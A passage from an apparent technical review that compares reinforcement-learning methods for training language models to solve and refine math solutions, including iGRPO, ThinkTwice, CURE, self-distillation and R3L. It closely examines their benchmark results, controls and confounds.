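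The paper lists the untrained DeepSeek 7B model's average as 61.93, but the six scores in its row average 67.82. Measured from 67.82, GRPO added about half a point and iGRPO another 1.6, so most of the total gain of two points came with the second phase. The printed average makes GRPO's gain look like more than six points. The row for the untrained OpenMath 14B model also looks wrong, because five of its six scores are identical to those of the 7B model. Neither problem affects the comparisons between training methods.

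iGRPO beats GRPO on all five models, by between 1.0 and 4.0 points. The largest gain is on Nemotron-H-8B, the only one of the five that had no earlier training in reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains there are most visible on benchmarks that punish near-misses, and name AIME 2025 and Minerva-Math. But the score on AIME 2025 rose only from 7.8% to 9.2%. Almost two-thirds of the four-point lead comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.3%, and MATH-500, where it rose from 73.1% to 78.8%. These are the easier benchmarks, so iGRPO seems to have helped most with problems that the model could often solve already. That is what one would expect if the method depends on finding a good draft.

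On the DeepSeek 7B model, more than half of iGRPO's lead over GRPO comes from AMC, where the five-point difference is two of the 40 questions. Without AMC, iGRPO leads GRPO by 0.9 points and Critique-GRPO by 0.4.

Gaps of this size could be chance. Hatamizadeh and colleagues average over 64 test runs on AIME and eight on the other benchmarks, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training. They don't report the spread across repeated training runs. Another ablation, which varies the penalty for drifting from the starting model, gives a rough indication of that spread. Its four settings scored 69.87, 70.23, 69.31 and 69.91, with no clear trend. That 0.9-point range is wider than the 0.7-point gap between iGRPO and Critique-GRPO on the same model. The advantage over GRPO is more believable because it recurs on every model.

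### Who wrote the critiques?

The comparison with Critique-GRPO is hard to interpret because Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't say where the critiques came from, which of the three kinds they used, or how they divided the eight completions. With only eight completions, instead of up to fourteen answers and seven critiques, the baseline could have used four direct responses and four refinements, or seven and one. With only one refinement, it couldn't have chosen a correct one from several.

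The budget may also count critiques as completions, which would leave even fewer answers. An equal budget is fairer to GRPO than the original comparison, but the result here applies to a reduced form of Critique-GRPO whose details are unknown.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that iGRPO leads because self-critique requires a model to devote capacity to verifying and critiquing, which the outcome reward improves only indirectly. In iGRPO, the policy writes only attempts at the question, and the checker scores each one directly. This objection applies to Self-Verification, which trains the policy to check answers. Critique-Coder also offers some support, since training on critique exercises alone didn't improve its model.

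The argument is weak against Critique-GRPO, because that method leaves the critique's text out of its update. If the policy writes its own critiques, generating them does take computation that could have gone to more answers, but a sufficiently useful critique could be worth it.

The two methods also differ in the prompt used for training, the share of refinements in the update and the use of shaping, so their scores don't establish whether a good draft is better feedback than a critique. A direct test would add a critique of the chosen draft to iGRPO's prompt and change nothing else. Most drafts on MATH are probably correct, so results should be reported separately for questions where all four drafts were wrong.

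### What else might explain the gain

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also added the drafting phase to DAPO and to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With the same number of completions, the average rose from 69.74 to 70.93 for DAPO and from 69.20 to 70.31 for GSPO, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular update rule. However, DAPO without drafts scored almost as high as iGRPO, which averaged 69.87. If these runs used the DeepSeek 7B model, as the scores suggest, then a better single-phase method achieved nearly the same improvement over GRPO without having to generate some answers before others.

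The iGRPO paper attributes part of the gain to exploration. On the DeepSeek 7B model, the policy's entropy started at 2.45 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) under both methods. Under GRPO it fell to 0.60 after 10% of training and 0.42 by 30%, then stayed flat. Under iGRPO it was still 0.80 at 15%, then fell to 0.48 at 30% and 0.44 at the end. Entropy clearly fell more slowly under iGRPO early on, but from 30% onwards the two methods differed by at most about 0.06 nats.

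The two entropy curves may also not measure the same thing. If entropy is averaged over training completions, the prompts include a draft under iGRPO but only the question under GRPO. A draft normally makes the next words easier to predict, so it is odd that both curves start at the same value. iGRPO's training rewards are higher throughout, but they are also hard to compare with GRPO's because iGRPO's refinements had the best of four drafts in the prompt.

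Replacing the checker with GPT-5, which scored each solution from 0 to 1, raised iGRPO's average from 69.87 to 70.81. Partial credit would help when all four drafts fail, because the software could pick the most nearly correct one. But the same scores served as rewards for the refinements, which can provide a training signal when every answer in a group fails, even without a draft. The paper has no GRPO run with the same judge, so the source of the 0.9-point gain is unclear.

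The ablations also lack a run with a randomly chosen draft and a run with a draft from another question. The second control is especially interesting because Deng's best result came from putting a wrong solution to an unrelated problem in the prompt. This raised MATH-500 accuracy to 72.0%, above the 70.8% of ordinary training, although the prompt contained nothing to revise. Deng suggests that the irrelevant text made the policy's answers more varied without giving it anything to copy. If iGRPO did equally well with unrelated drafts, the drafts could come from an earlier step, and the policy would not have to finish one set of answers before starting the next.

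## One model trained both to solve and to retry in ThinkTwice and CURE

Critique-GRPO and iGRPO use a second phase to improve training, then test the model on the question alone. ThinkTwice and CURE instead treat retrying as a useful skill in itself, so the trained model can answer a question, review its answer and try again. This generates extra text for every question, so the second attempt has to be compared with other ways of using the same computation.

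### Two updates on the same problems

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two kinds of GRPO step. In the first, the policy writes eight direct responses to each of 32 problems, and the trainer updates the policy on them. The trainer then picks one response per problem at random, whether right or wrong. In the second step, the updated policy writes eight refinements of each chosen response. The checker scores them 0 or 1 as before, and the trainer updates the policy again.

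The refinement prompt is a conversation containing the problem, the chosen solution as the model's earlier reply, and a fixed instruction to review that solution step by step. If there is a mistake, the model should point it out and explain the correct approach. Otherwise, it should verify the steps and explain them more clearly. It then gives a refined solution and answer. The prompt does not indicate whether the earlier solution was right.

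Critique is not a separate step, but a refinement can begin with one. The update trains the policy on both the critique and the new solution, although only the final answer affects the reward. As in iGRPO, each update conditions on the prompt the policy was given when it wrote the text, so the first step adjusts $\pi(y \mid q)$ and the second adjusts $\pi(y' \mid q, y)$.

ThinkTwice chooses the solution to refine at random, so the chance that it is correct matches the policy's current success rate. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the solution it refines is correct 20% of the time. In iGRPO, which picks the best of four drafts, that figure would be 59%. ThinkTwice therefore gives the policy many more failures to repair.

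Refinement can also provide a training signal when every direct response in a group fails. Suppose all eight direct responses are wrong, but each refinement has a 20% chance of success. The eight refinements then include both right and wrong answers 83% of the time. However, this signal trains the policy to solve the problem with a failed attempt in view, not from the question alone.

### From repairing to preserving

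Jiao and colleagues describe a shift during training that they call "rectify-then-fortify". The second step mostly corrects wrong solutions early in training, then later mostly preserves correct solutions and shortens them.

ThinkTwice measures the effect of refinement on the training problems at successive checkpoints. The fix rate is the share of wrong solutions that become right after refinement, and the damage rate is the share of right solutions that become wrong. The ThinkTwice model had a higher fix rate than a GRPO-trained model throughout, peaking around the middle of training. Its damage rate fell almost to zero in the second half, while the GRPO model's stayed more than five times the rate at ThinkTwice's best checkpoint, step 220. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because by that step the model had been trained on at most 7,040 of the 7,500 problems.

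The balance between repairs and damage described for Critique-RL also explains why the same 0/1 reward produces such a shift. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also state in *Beyond Self-Consistency* that refinement helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. When half the first solutions are right, a change of one percentage point in either the repair or damage rate changes the final accuracy by half a point. When 90% are right, an extra point of damage lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, while an extra point of repair adds only 0.1. At that level, with a repair rate of 20%, refinement lowers accuracy by 2.5 points if the damage rate is 5% and raises it by 1.1 points if the damage rate is 1%. As the policy improves, most of the remaining reward therefore comes from not spoiling correct answers.

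Much of the change therefore comes from the policy having fewer wrong solutions to fix later in training. The fix rate itself peaked midway, not at the start. The policy also has less to learn from the second step by then, because at a damage rate of 1%, eight refinements of a right solution are all right 92% of the time and then give no signal.

One printed case follows a single problem through both periods. The problem is to find the maximum of $(x-y)/(x^4+y^4+6)$, which is 1/4. At step 30, the first solution reached the equation $-\tfrac{3}{8}d^4 + 6 = 0$, where $d = x - y$, but concluded that $d^4 = 1$. The refinement identified the error, corrected the value to 16 and got the right maximum. By step 220, the first solution was right but took 1,373 words and included several abandoned approaches, while the refinement took 374 words. A GRPO-trained model solved this problem at both points,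 so the case illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show an advantage in accuracy.

### Scores with and without the second pass

The tests used Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, two small open-weight models already tuned to follow instructions, on five mathematics benchmarks with 1,526 problems in total. The scores are pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four answers is right. For the refined scores, the model refined each first answer once, and only the refined answer counted.

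| Training | Qwen3-4B, first answer | Qwen3-4B, refined | Olmo3-7B, first answer | Olmo3-7B, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.8 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 66.7 |
| DAPO | 64.5 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| ThinkTwice | 65.6 | 71.9 | 64.2 | 69.4 |

ThinkTwice has the best average in every column. After refinement, it leads GRPO by 4.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.3 on Olmo3-7B, but it already led by 3.4 and 1.8 points on the first answers. Training on refinement increased the gain from the second pass by only 1.1 and 1.5 points compared with GRPO training.

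The difference is larger on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice led GRPO by 5.1 points before refinement and by 11.5 points after. On Olmo3-7B, both methods scored about 39% before refinement, and ThinkTwice led by 3.3 points after.

A model's refined score depends on both the quality of its first answers and its skill at revising them, so Jiao and colleagues also had every model refine every other model's solutions. ThinkTwice produced the best refined score whichever model had written the original, so it learned something about revision that applies beyond its own typical mistakes.

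### A second attempt or more room to finish

Part of the benefit of refinement may come from the limit on answer length, which was 3,000 tokens in both training and testing. A solution that reaches the limit before its final answer counts as wrong. The second pass then gives the model another 3,000 tokens, with its earlier work in the prompt.

The printed cases suggest that this happened often. In four examples from early in ThinkTwice's training, the first solution was wrong and contained 1,138 to 1,280 words of dense mathematics. Three of the four have no final answer. In one, about the area of an octagon, the model had found the side directions and corner coordinates but then kept changing its approach to computing the area. The refinement used the same plan and completed the solution in 633 words. The GRPO-trained model's refinement of its own solution was still expanding terms when it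 reached the limit.

The untrained Qwen3-4B gives further reason for suspicion. With no training in refinement, it raised its AIME score from 29.2% to 45.3% in one refinement pass. That gain of 16.1 points nearly matches the 16.3 points ThinkTwice gained from its second pass. When Wu and colleagues allowed another version of Qwen3-4B up to 38,912 tokens per answer, each round of refinement fixed only 3.8% of the wrong answers on two recent competitions.

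Jiao and colleagues argue that refinement does more than give the model a longer token limit, because refinements of correct solutions became much shorter during training. That is good evidence that the model learned to remove clutter, but it doesn't show what happened to the wrong solutions, whose correction raises the score. The limit could also explain part of the shortening, since a refinement cut off by the limit gets no reward. A comparison with a single answer of up to 6,000 tokens would separate the effect of refinement from that of the extra length.

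### How much the first answers improve

ThinkTwice's first answers score 3.4 and 1.8 points higher than GRPO's, even though half of its training steps go to refinement. Each phase appears to count as one step, so over the same number of steps ThinkTwice generates as many answers as GRPO but for half as many problems, and training reportedly takes 3% longer.

The comparison with DAPO on Qwen3-4B is closer, with ThinkTwice ahead by 1.0 point on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from Minerva-Math, where DAPO scored below the untrained model. On the other four benchmarks, their averages differ by 0.2 points. On Olmo3-7B, ThinkTwice beats DAPO's first answers on all five benchmarks.

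CIPO, a related method from *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence that practice at correction can improve first answers. It trains on direct responses and corrections of earlier answers in the same update, again with the earlier answer left in the prompt. At each step, it generates eight direct responses to each of 128 questions and the same number of corrections. Unlike ThinkTwice, it adjusts the mix of right and wrong starting answers during training and favours questions of medium difficulty.

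Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with twice the usual number of samples, which is a control that most studies in this area lack. The averages below are for first answers on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| GRPO, 128 questions with 8 answers each | 59.8 |
| GRPO, 256 questions with 8 answers each | 59.7 |
| GRPO, 128 questions with 16 answers each | 61.1 |
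| CIPO, 8 answers and 8 corrections | 64.4 |

The correction samples beat additional direct responses by 3.3 points, so the advantage on this model can't come only from generating more text. On programming, CIPO beat the best GRPO run by 1.4 points with the model Seed-Coder-8B. CIPO seems to improve a model's ability to write solutions more than its ability to judge them. On the math part of CriticBench, CIPO's correction score was 4.7 points above GRPO's, but its score for judging answers was only 0.1 points higher.

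CIPO subtracts an extra penalty when the policy turns a right answer into a wrong one. This penalty should have no effect under the paper's advantage formula, because all the corrections in a group start from the same answer. If that answer is right, the penalty lowers the reward of every failure in the group by the same amount, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The penalty would matter only if the software computes advantages differently.

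Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether training on refinement improves first answers. Their method uses no answer key. The model solves a question, refines its solution, and then trains to match, token by token, the predictions its original version makes when shown these solutions. In one ablation, they trained Qwen3-4B only on refining, with an earlier solution always in the prompt. Its first answers still improved, from 65.0% to 69.4% on AIME 2026 and from 42.7% to 45.0% on HMMT 2026. Training only on first answers gave 68.6% and 44.2%. Both competitions have few questions, and the model trained on those questions without labels, but the result supports ThinkTwice's assumption that solving and refining overlap considerably as skills.

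### Anchoring on a wrong solution

ThinkTwice leaves the earlier solution in the prompt. If that solution is wrong, it can cause anchoring, where the model repeats an error that is in its context. The model may identify the answer as wrong but still set up the problem the same way and make the same mistake or a similar one.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in eleven models on eight reasoning tasks in *Contextual Drag*. They chose questions that strong open-weight models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, put one or two of the wrong solutions in the prompt, and told the model to verify each one before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with answering from the question alone, but the effect depends heavily on the model. On 21 questions from HMMT 2025, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 58.6% to 20.5%.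 GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%.

To see what the models were copying, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two attempts are. When the prompt included a wrong attempt, the models' new attempts were much closer to it than attempts they made without it in the prompt.

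Telling the model that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. When the Nemotron models found the error themselves, they performed about as well as they did from the question alone, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy even after correctly rejecting the solution. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers kept improving.

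Gu, De and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They found that independent attempts beat attempts that build on each other. The main cause appeared to be that a model explores less once it has seen its previous answers. Neither the longer prompts nor the way of combining the answers explained most of the gap.

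### Restarting from a hint

*CURE* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to solve a problem, verify its own solution, criticise it, and explore again. The critique is a high-level hint about strategy. To counter anchoring, the policy then restarts from a fresh context that includes the hint but not the failed solution, which it might otherwise copy.

The second attempt thus has the form $\pi(y' \mid q, h)$, where $h$ is the hint, instead of ThinkTwice's $\pi(y' \mid q, y)$. The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 76,800 mathematics questions, after removing those with only two possible answers. The exclusion makes sense for a method that uses retries, because learning that one of two answers is wrong reveals the correct one.

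Cheng and colleagues' experiments show what taking out the wrong reasoning can achieve. In one of them, an untrained model wrote a general strategy from the question alone, then used it to filter the wrong solution, keeping only steps that seemed correct and useful. The model solved the problem with this filtered text in its prompt. The results on HMMT 2025 were:

| Model | Question alone | With a wrong solution | With the filtered solution |
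|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 42.9 |

Across these six models and three tasks, filtering beat leaving the wrong solution in place in all 18 comparisons, but it beat starting from the question alone in only five. Filtering avoids the harm of anchoring, but so does a fresh attempt, which takes less compute. CURE's hint is therefore worthwhile only if it contributes something that a fresh attempt would lack.

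If the policy has misunderstood the problem, the hint may also repeat the same misguided strategy in fewer words. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they had models rewrite a wrong solution before using it. Rewriting worked less reliably than filtering, and they suspect the original error influenced the new version.

Instead of removing an error from the prompt, researchers can train the model to disregard it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to check a solution in the prompt, reuse it if it was right, and otherwise reason from scratch. With a wrong solution in the prompt, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached from the question alone. On AIME 2025, the gain was only two points. The trained model also became worse at using correct solutions, a serious drawback when many first answers are right.

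Wu and colleagues also found a drawback to removal. They had Qwen3-4B refine its answers ten times and varied what it could see of the previous attempt.

| What the model saw | Wrong answers fixed per round | Right answers broken per round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, presented neutrally | 3.8% | 2.0% | 63.6 |
| Full solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.4 |
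| Final answer only | 7.0% | 4.0% | 59.3 |
| Solution to an unrelated question | 14.4% | 13.8% | 50.6 |

First answers averaged 53.8% accuracy. Hiding the reasoning nearly doubled the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers, as the anchoring account predicts. It also doubled the rate at which the model changed right answers to wrong ones, because the model no longer had the reasoning that supported them. Leaving the full solution in view worked best in this test. The instruction to check and correct, which resembles ThinkTwice's, made the untrained model less likely both to fix wrong answers and to spoil right ones.

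CURE can avoid much of this damage if it restarts only when the policy rejects its first answer. The gain then depends on which answers the policy rejects. Suppose it rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and a restart succeeds 20% of the time after a wrong answer and 80% after a right one. The fix rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, and the damage rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 1%. If half the first answers are right, accuracy rises from 50% to 55.5%. If the policy approves every answer, it never restarts and accuracy stays at 50%.

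That last case occurred in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), which tested Reflexion, an older prompting method in which a model retries only after labeling its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled its own answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried. CURE's verification training should make this less likely, but the usefulness of the retry still depends on the accuracy of the verdict that triggers it.

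### Refining or sampling again

The computation used for refinement could instead generate more independent answers. Mirzaei compared refinement with sampling several answers and taking the most common one, using equal numbers of generated tokens and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Methods in which a model inspects its own output did worse than sampling in all 18 comparisons involving them. At 7 billion parameters, repeated rewriting was still 3.6 to 10.1 points worse.

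None of Mirzaei's models were trained to refine their solutions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from ThinkTwice or CURE. Newer models may also make better use of their earlier attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B refined its solutions without extra training and beat a majority vote by 2.1 points using a similar number of tokens.

ThinkTwice's published averages don't compare refined and direct answers at equal compute. A refined pass@4 score takes eight generations, four first answers and four refinements, while the unrefined score takes four. A fairer baseline for the refined 71.9% on Qwen3-4B would be the same model's pass@8 on direct responses, or slightly more attempts if the compute for processing the refinement prompts, which contain a full earlier solution, is included. Pass@4 also counts a problem as solved if any of the four answers is right, but a user without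 an answer key still has to choose one.

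## Criticising only selected failures in critique-conditioned self-distillation and R3L

ThinkTwice revises a randomly chosen answer to every question, even if that answer was already right. Two other methods from 2026 use the second phase only for failures. Critique-conditioned self-distillation criticises a wrong answer only if another answer to the same question was right. In R3L, the model reviews each of its attempts and retries the unsatisfactory ones from the step where they seem to have gone wrong.

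### A model that rates its own tokens

On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher. The student answers from the question alone. The teacher's prompt also contains extra information, usually a worked solution. The teacher generates no text and only computes probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The update then moves the student's predictions at each token towards the teacher's.

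In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student's prompt contains only this problem. The teacher's prompt also contains the derivative, $6x+2$, and the answer, 14, followed by an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. If the student writes $6x+5$, the teacher should assign the 5 a low probability.

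For a question $q$, a solution $s$ and an answer $y$, the rating of token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid q, s, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

If the solution lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the rating is −1.61. Zhao and colleagues' main version compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the student wrote.

Each token gets its own rating, which doesn't depend on the other answers in the group, so a group in which every answer failed still provides a training signal. For self-distillation, Zhao and colleagues needed one answer of 1,024 tokens per question, while their GRPO runs used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.4% with self-distillation and 37.7% with GRPO, each at its best checkpoint. The scores for Qwen3-8B were much closer, at 64.8% with self-distillation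 and 64.0% with GRPO.

A model that has seen the solution also writes in a different style, with less hesitation. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *RLCSD* that the gap between teacher and student was about three times as large on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" as on numbers and mathematical symbols. Their method rates each token twice, once with a correct solution in the prompt and once with a wrong one, and labels both solutions correct. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the effect of style. The difference then scales GRPO's advantage for each token without changing its sign.

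### Finding the error takes a search

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, argue that the deeper problem is that the teacher only rates tokens. It never has to compare the answer with the solution until they diverge, which is what locating a mistake requires. To fix this, they have a model write a critique and then put it in the teacher's prompt in place of the solution.

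To test this, they collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. A grader model marked the errors, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both had to confirm each one. They then compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after correct sentences in the same answer. If the teacher can locate the error, its predictions should shift more after the error than elsewhere, giving a positive localisation score. If it can also correct the student, it should lower the probability of what the student wrote there, giving a negative correction score. They subtracted the effect of a solution or critique for an unrelated problem and expressed both scores in standard deviations.

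The table shows localisation and then correction on the hardest mathematics problems.

| Model rating its own answers | Solution in the prompt | Its own critique | GPT-5.2's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.07 / +0.17 | +0.18 / −0.07 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | −0.01 / −0.03 | +0.33 / −0.14 | +0.88 / −0.49 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | +0.15 / −0.06 | +0.40 / −0.42 | +1.20 / −0.62 |

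The solution alone has little effect at the error, while GPT-5.2's critique, written using the same solution, has a clear effect. The one exception is Olmo-3-32B-Think on the logic puzzles, where the solution alone gave a correction score of −0.41, about the same as GPT-5.2's critique.

Each critique quotes the faulty sentences and gives a reason for each. Removing the reasons on the logic puzzles barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's localisation score but weakened its correction score from −0.62 to −0.16. The quote therefore mainly helps the teacher locate the error, and the reason helps it decide what to change. With the full critique, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the teacher's top prediction for 24% of the tokens after an error and 8% of those after a sound sentence. With the solution instead of the critique, the figure was 5% in both places.

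There is weaker evidence that a model can find its own errors by writing a critique. For about 20% of its answers, Qwen3-1.7B wrote a critique that quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error. The answers are around 500 sentences long and a critique can contain five quotes, so random quotes would be that close to a given error up to 11% of the time. On the logic puzzles, Olmo-3-7B-Think had a lower localisation score with its own critique than with the solution. However, the 32-billion-parameter model's self-critiques did localise errors on all three sets of problems.

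One example shows what a weak critic gets wrong. The problem asks for the residue of $\sin(1/z)$, the coefficient of $1/z in its series expansion. Qwen3-1.7B answered 0, reasoning that the function has no poles, but the coefficient is 1. In its critique of this answer, GPT-5.2 quoted the three sentences containing the errors and pointed out the missing term. Qwen3-1.7B's critique quoted its final answer and a line from its own instructions. It also stated that the residue is 1, but the solution in its prompt gave that answer.

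*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) raises a broader objection to token ratings. The ratings measure how a prediction changes when the prompt contains more information, but training requires a measure of how the result would change if the token were different. A critique can also distort the ratings by quoting a passage, which can make the model more likely to repeat it. When Maniparambil and colleagues tested errors labelled by people, GPT-5's critiques lowered the probability of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's faulty text only after the researchers excluded the quoted tokens.

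### What the critiques add in training

Maniparambil and colleagues then trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the task is to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Each of the 100 training steps used 16 puzzles, with eight answers per puzzle. A critic read the puzzle, a wrong answer and a verified derivation, then wrote a critique, but the policy didn't write a refinement. The teacher scored the answer's tokens with the critique in its prompt. The added update lowered the probability of tokens that the teacher scored as less likely than the student did, but only in the sentence quoted in the critique and the next 50 tokens.

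The training puzzles had four to eight people, and the main test used larger puzzles with nine to eleven.

| Training | Critic | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% |
| RLCSD | – | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |
| RLCSD with critiques | Frozen copy of the starting model | 59.3% |

Adding critiques to GRPO helped about as much as switching to RLCSD, and doing both helped more than either. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5-mini's critiques raised RLCSD's score by 3.9 points, and self-critiques raised it by two-thirds as much. However, there were only 300 of these puzzles, so the 3.9-point gain amounts to about twelve puzzles, and the difference between the two critics to about four. On new puzzles of the training sizes, RLCSD scored 74.5% without critiques, 75.4% with GPT-5-mini's and 73.5% with self-critiques.

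Both critics had the derivation in their prompts, so self-critique here means finding an error with help. The training runs also didn't test critiques written for other puzzles, a control that Maniparambil and colleagues did use when they analysed the ratings. Part of the gain could therefore come from penalising a short passage of each wrong answer more heavily, whether or not that passage contained the error.

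### Mixed groups or all-failed groups

Only 16 to 18 of the 128 answers in each step received a critique, because the critic saw only wrong answers from groups that also contained right ones. This is surprising because, according to the paper's introduction, extra supervision is most useful for groups in which every answer failed. The choice fits RLCSD, which discards all other groups, but a critique based on a derivation doesn't need a correct answer from the same group.

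The rule strongly affects which questions are critiqued. In a group of eight, a wrong answer qualifies only if at least one of the other seven is right. If the policy solves the question with probability $p$, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^7$.

| Success rate $p$ | Wrong answers that receive a critique |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 99% |

GRPO already gets a training signal from a mixed group, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it penalises all failures equally, even those that are partly correct. A critique can focus the penalty on the faulty passage. The policy can then learn to avoid a mistake on questions it sometimes solves, which should help it solve them more often. It doesn't gain a new solution, because the group already contained one.

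An all-failed group has no success to reinforce, so *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration as the central problem for such groups. Penalising one faulty sentence still leaves many other ways to go wrong. A correct refinement, as in Critique-GRPO, gives the policy a whole solution to learn from, but if every refinement fails, the extra work of generating them is wasted.

Phan and colleagues show that the benefit depends on how often all the guided attempts at a question fail, so the average success rate of refinements can be misleading. With an overall success rate of 10%, for example, four guided attempts produce at least one success on 34% of questions if the rate is the same for every question, but on only 10% if guidance always works on one question in ten and never on the others.

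In a small pilot, Maniparambil and colleagues tried critiques on all-failed groups, using four 16-person puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed 64 times each. The teacher's ratings served as the advantage at the error, and a positive term on the text before it balanced them. Over 30 steps, plain GRPO solved one puzzle, and the version with critiques solved two of the other three.

This could still be luck. Each method was run once, with about 240 attempts per puzzle. A policy that solves a puzzle 0.5% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 64 times in a row, but also a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 240 attempts.

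A signal from all-failed groups may not improve the model. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trained a model for operations research, compared plain GRPO with three remedies for groups that give no signal, including one that replaced a failed answer with a stored correct one. After these tests, it kept ordinary group averages in its main recipe.

A third option is to criticise every wrong answer regardless of its group, as CriticOPD does in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026). A larger teacher model, given the correct answer, lists the errors in the student's solution. The student rewrites the solution from just after the last error, then trains on the new part without the critique in its prompt. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 50.1% with ordinary distillation from the same teacher.

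Replacing the critique and correct answer with generic feedback lowered CriticOPD's score by only 1.5 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come simply from rewriting failed answers, much as the verdict alone accounted for a large part of Critique-GRPO's gain. The scores don't separate mixed groups from all-failed ones, so it is still unclear how best to use a limited number of critiques. A direct test would give each kind of group the same number of critiques from the same critic.

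### Where R3L restarts an attempt

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed R3L for tasks with many steps, where a late mistake can ruin an otherwise good attempt. The policy makes four attempts at a task, then writes a short report on each, using feedback from the environment such as error messages. In each report, it classifies the attempt as a success, an inefficient success or a failure, explains the cause, suggests an improvement and names the earliest step where the problem appeared.

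If the attempt is marked as a success in the report, the policy doesn't retry it. Otherwise, the software returns the environment to the step given in the report, adds the report to the prompt and lets the policy continue from there. R3L can therefore retry failures in both mixed and all-failed groups. In mathematics, where the environment gives no error messages, the guidance comes from a comparison with the correct answer and includes the type of error but not the answer.

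R3L reuses everything before the restart point. The training text joins those original steps to the new ones but omits the report. This omission makes the new steps off-policy, as in Critique-GRPO. R3L doesn't correct for this, and it also drops GRPO's clipping and drift penalty. When a retry earns a higher reward than the original attempt, supervised training on the report and the guided retry helps the policy keep its ability to write reports and to use them in retries.

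In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to put a keychain in a dresser. It spends 25 steps revisiting the same places and never checks the second armchair, where the keychain is. The report gives the lack of a systematic search as the cause and step 0 as the point to retry from, so the agent starts again and finishes in eight steps.

In another example, the policy must count the whole numbers up to 120 that are multiples of 3 or 5, but not both. It answers 56, 40 and 8 in its three tries. According to the report, the policy misread "but not both", and a retry from the beginning gives the correct answer, 48. But the report doesn't mention that the policy had already calculated 48 in its second try and then rejected it. Both examples restart from the beginning, so neither shows the benefit of keeping earlier steps.

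Shi and colleagues also compared the chosen steps with reference labels. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the 7-billion-parameter model chose a step at most one away from the labelled step in 57% of cases at training step 100 and 76% at step 400. At step 400, retries succeeded 85% of the time after a correct choice and 43% after a wrong one. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that accurate choices cause better retries, but an easy task could make both a correct choice and a successful retry more likely.

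### Credit after the restart and extra weight for success

The original attempt and its retry are identical up to the restart point, so R3L updates the policy only on what follows. Suppose an agent makes six sensible choices while shopping and then selects the wrong size. GRPO would penalise all seven actions, while R3L penalises only the last one if the report correctly identifies it as the mistake. If the report places the mistake too late, the retry still contains it and the update doesn't penalise it.

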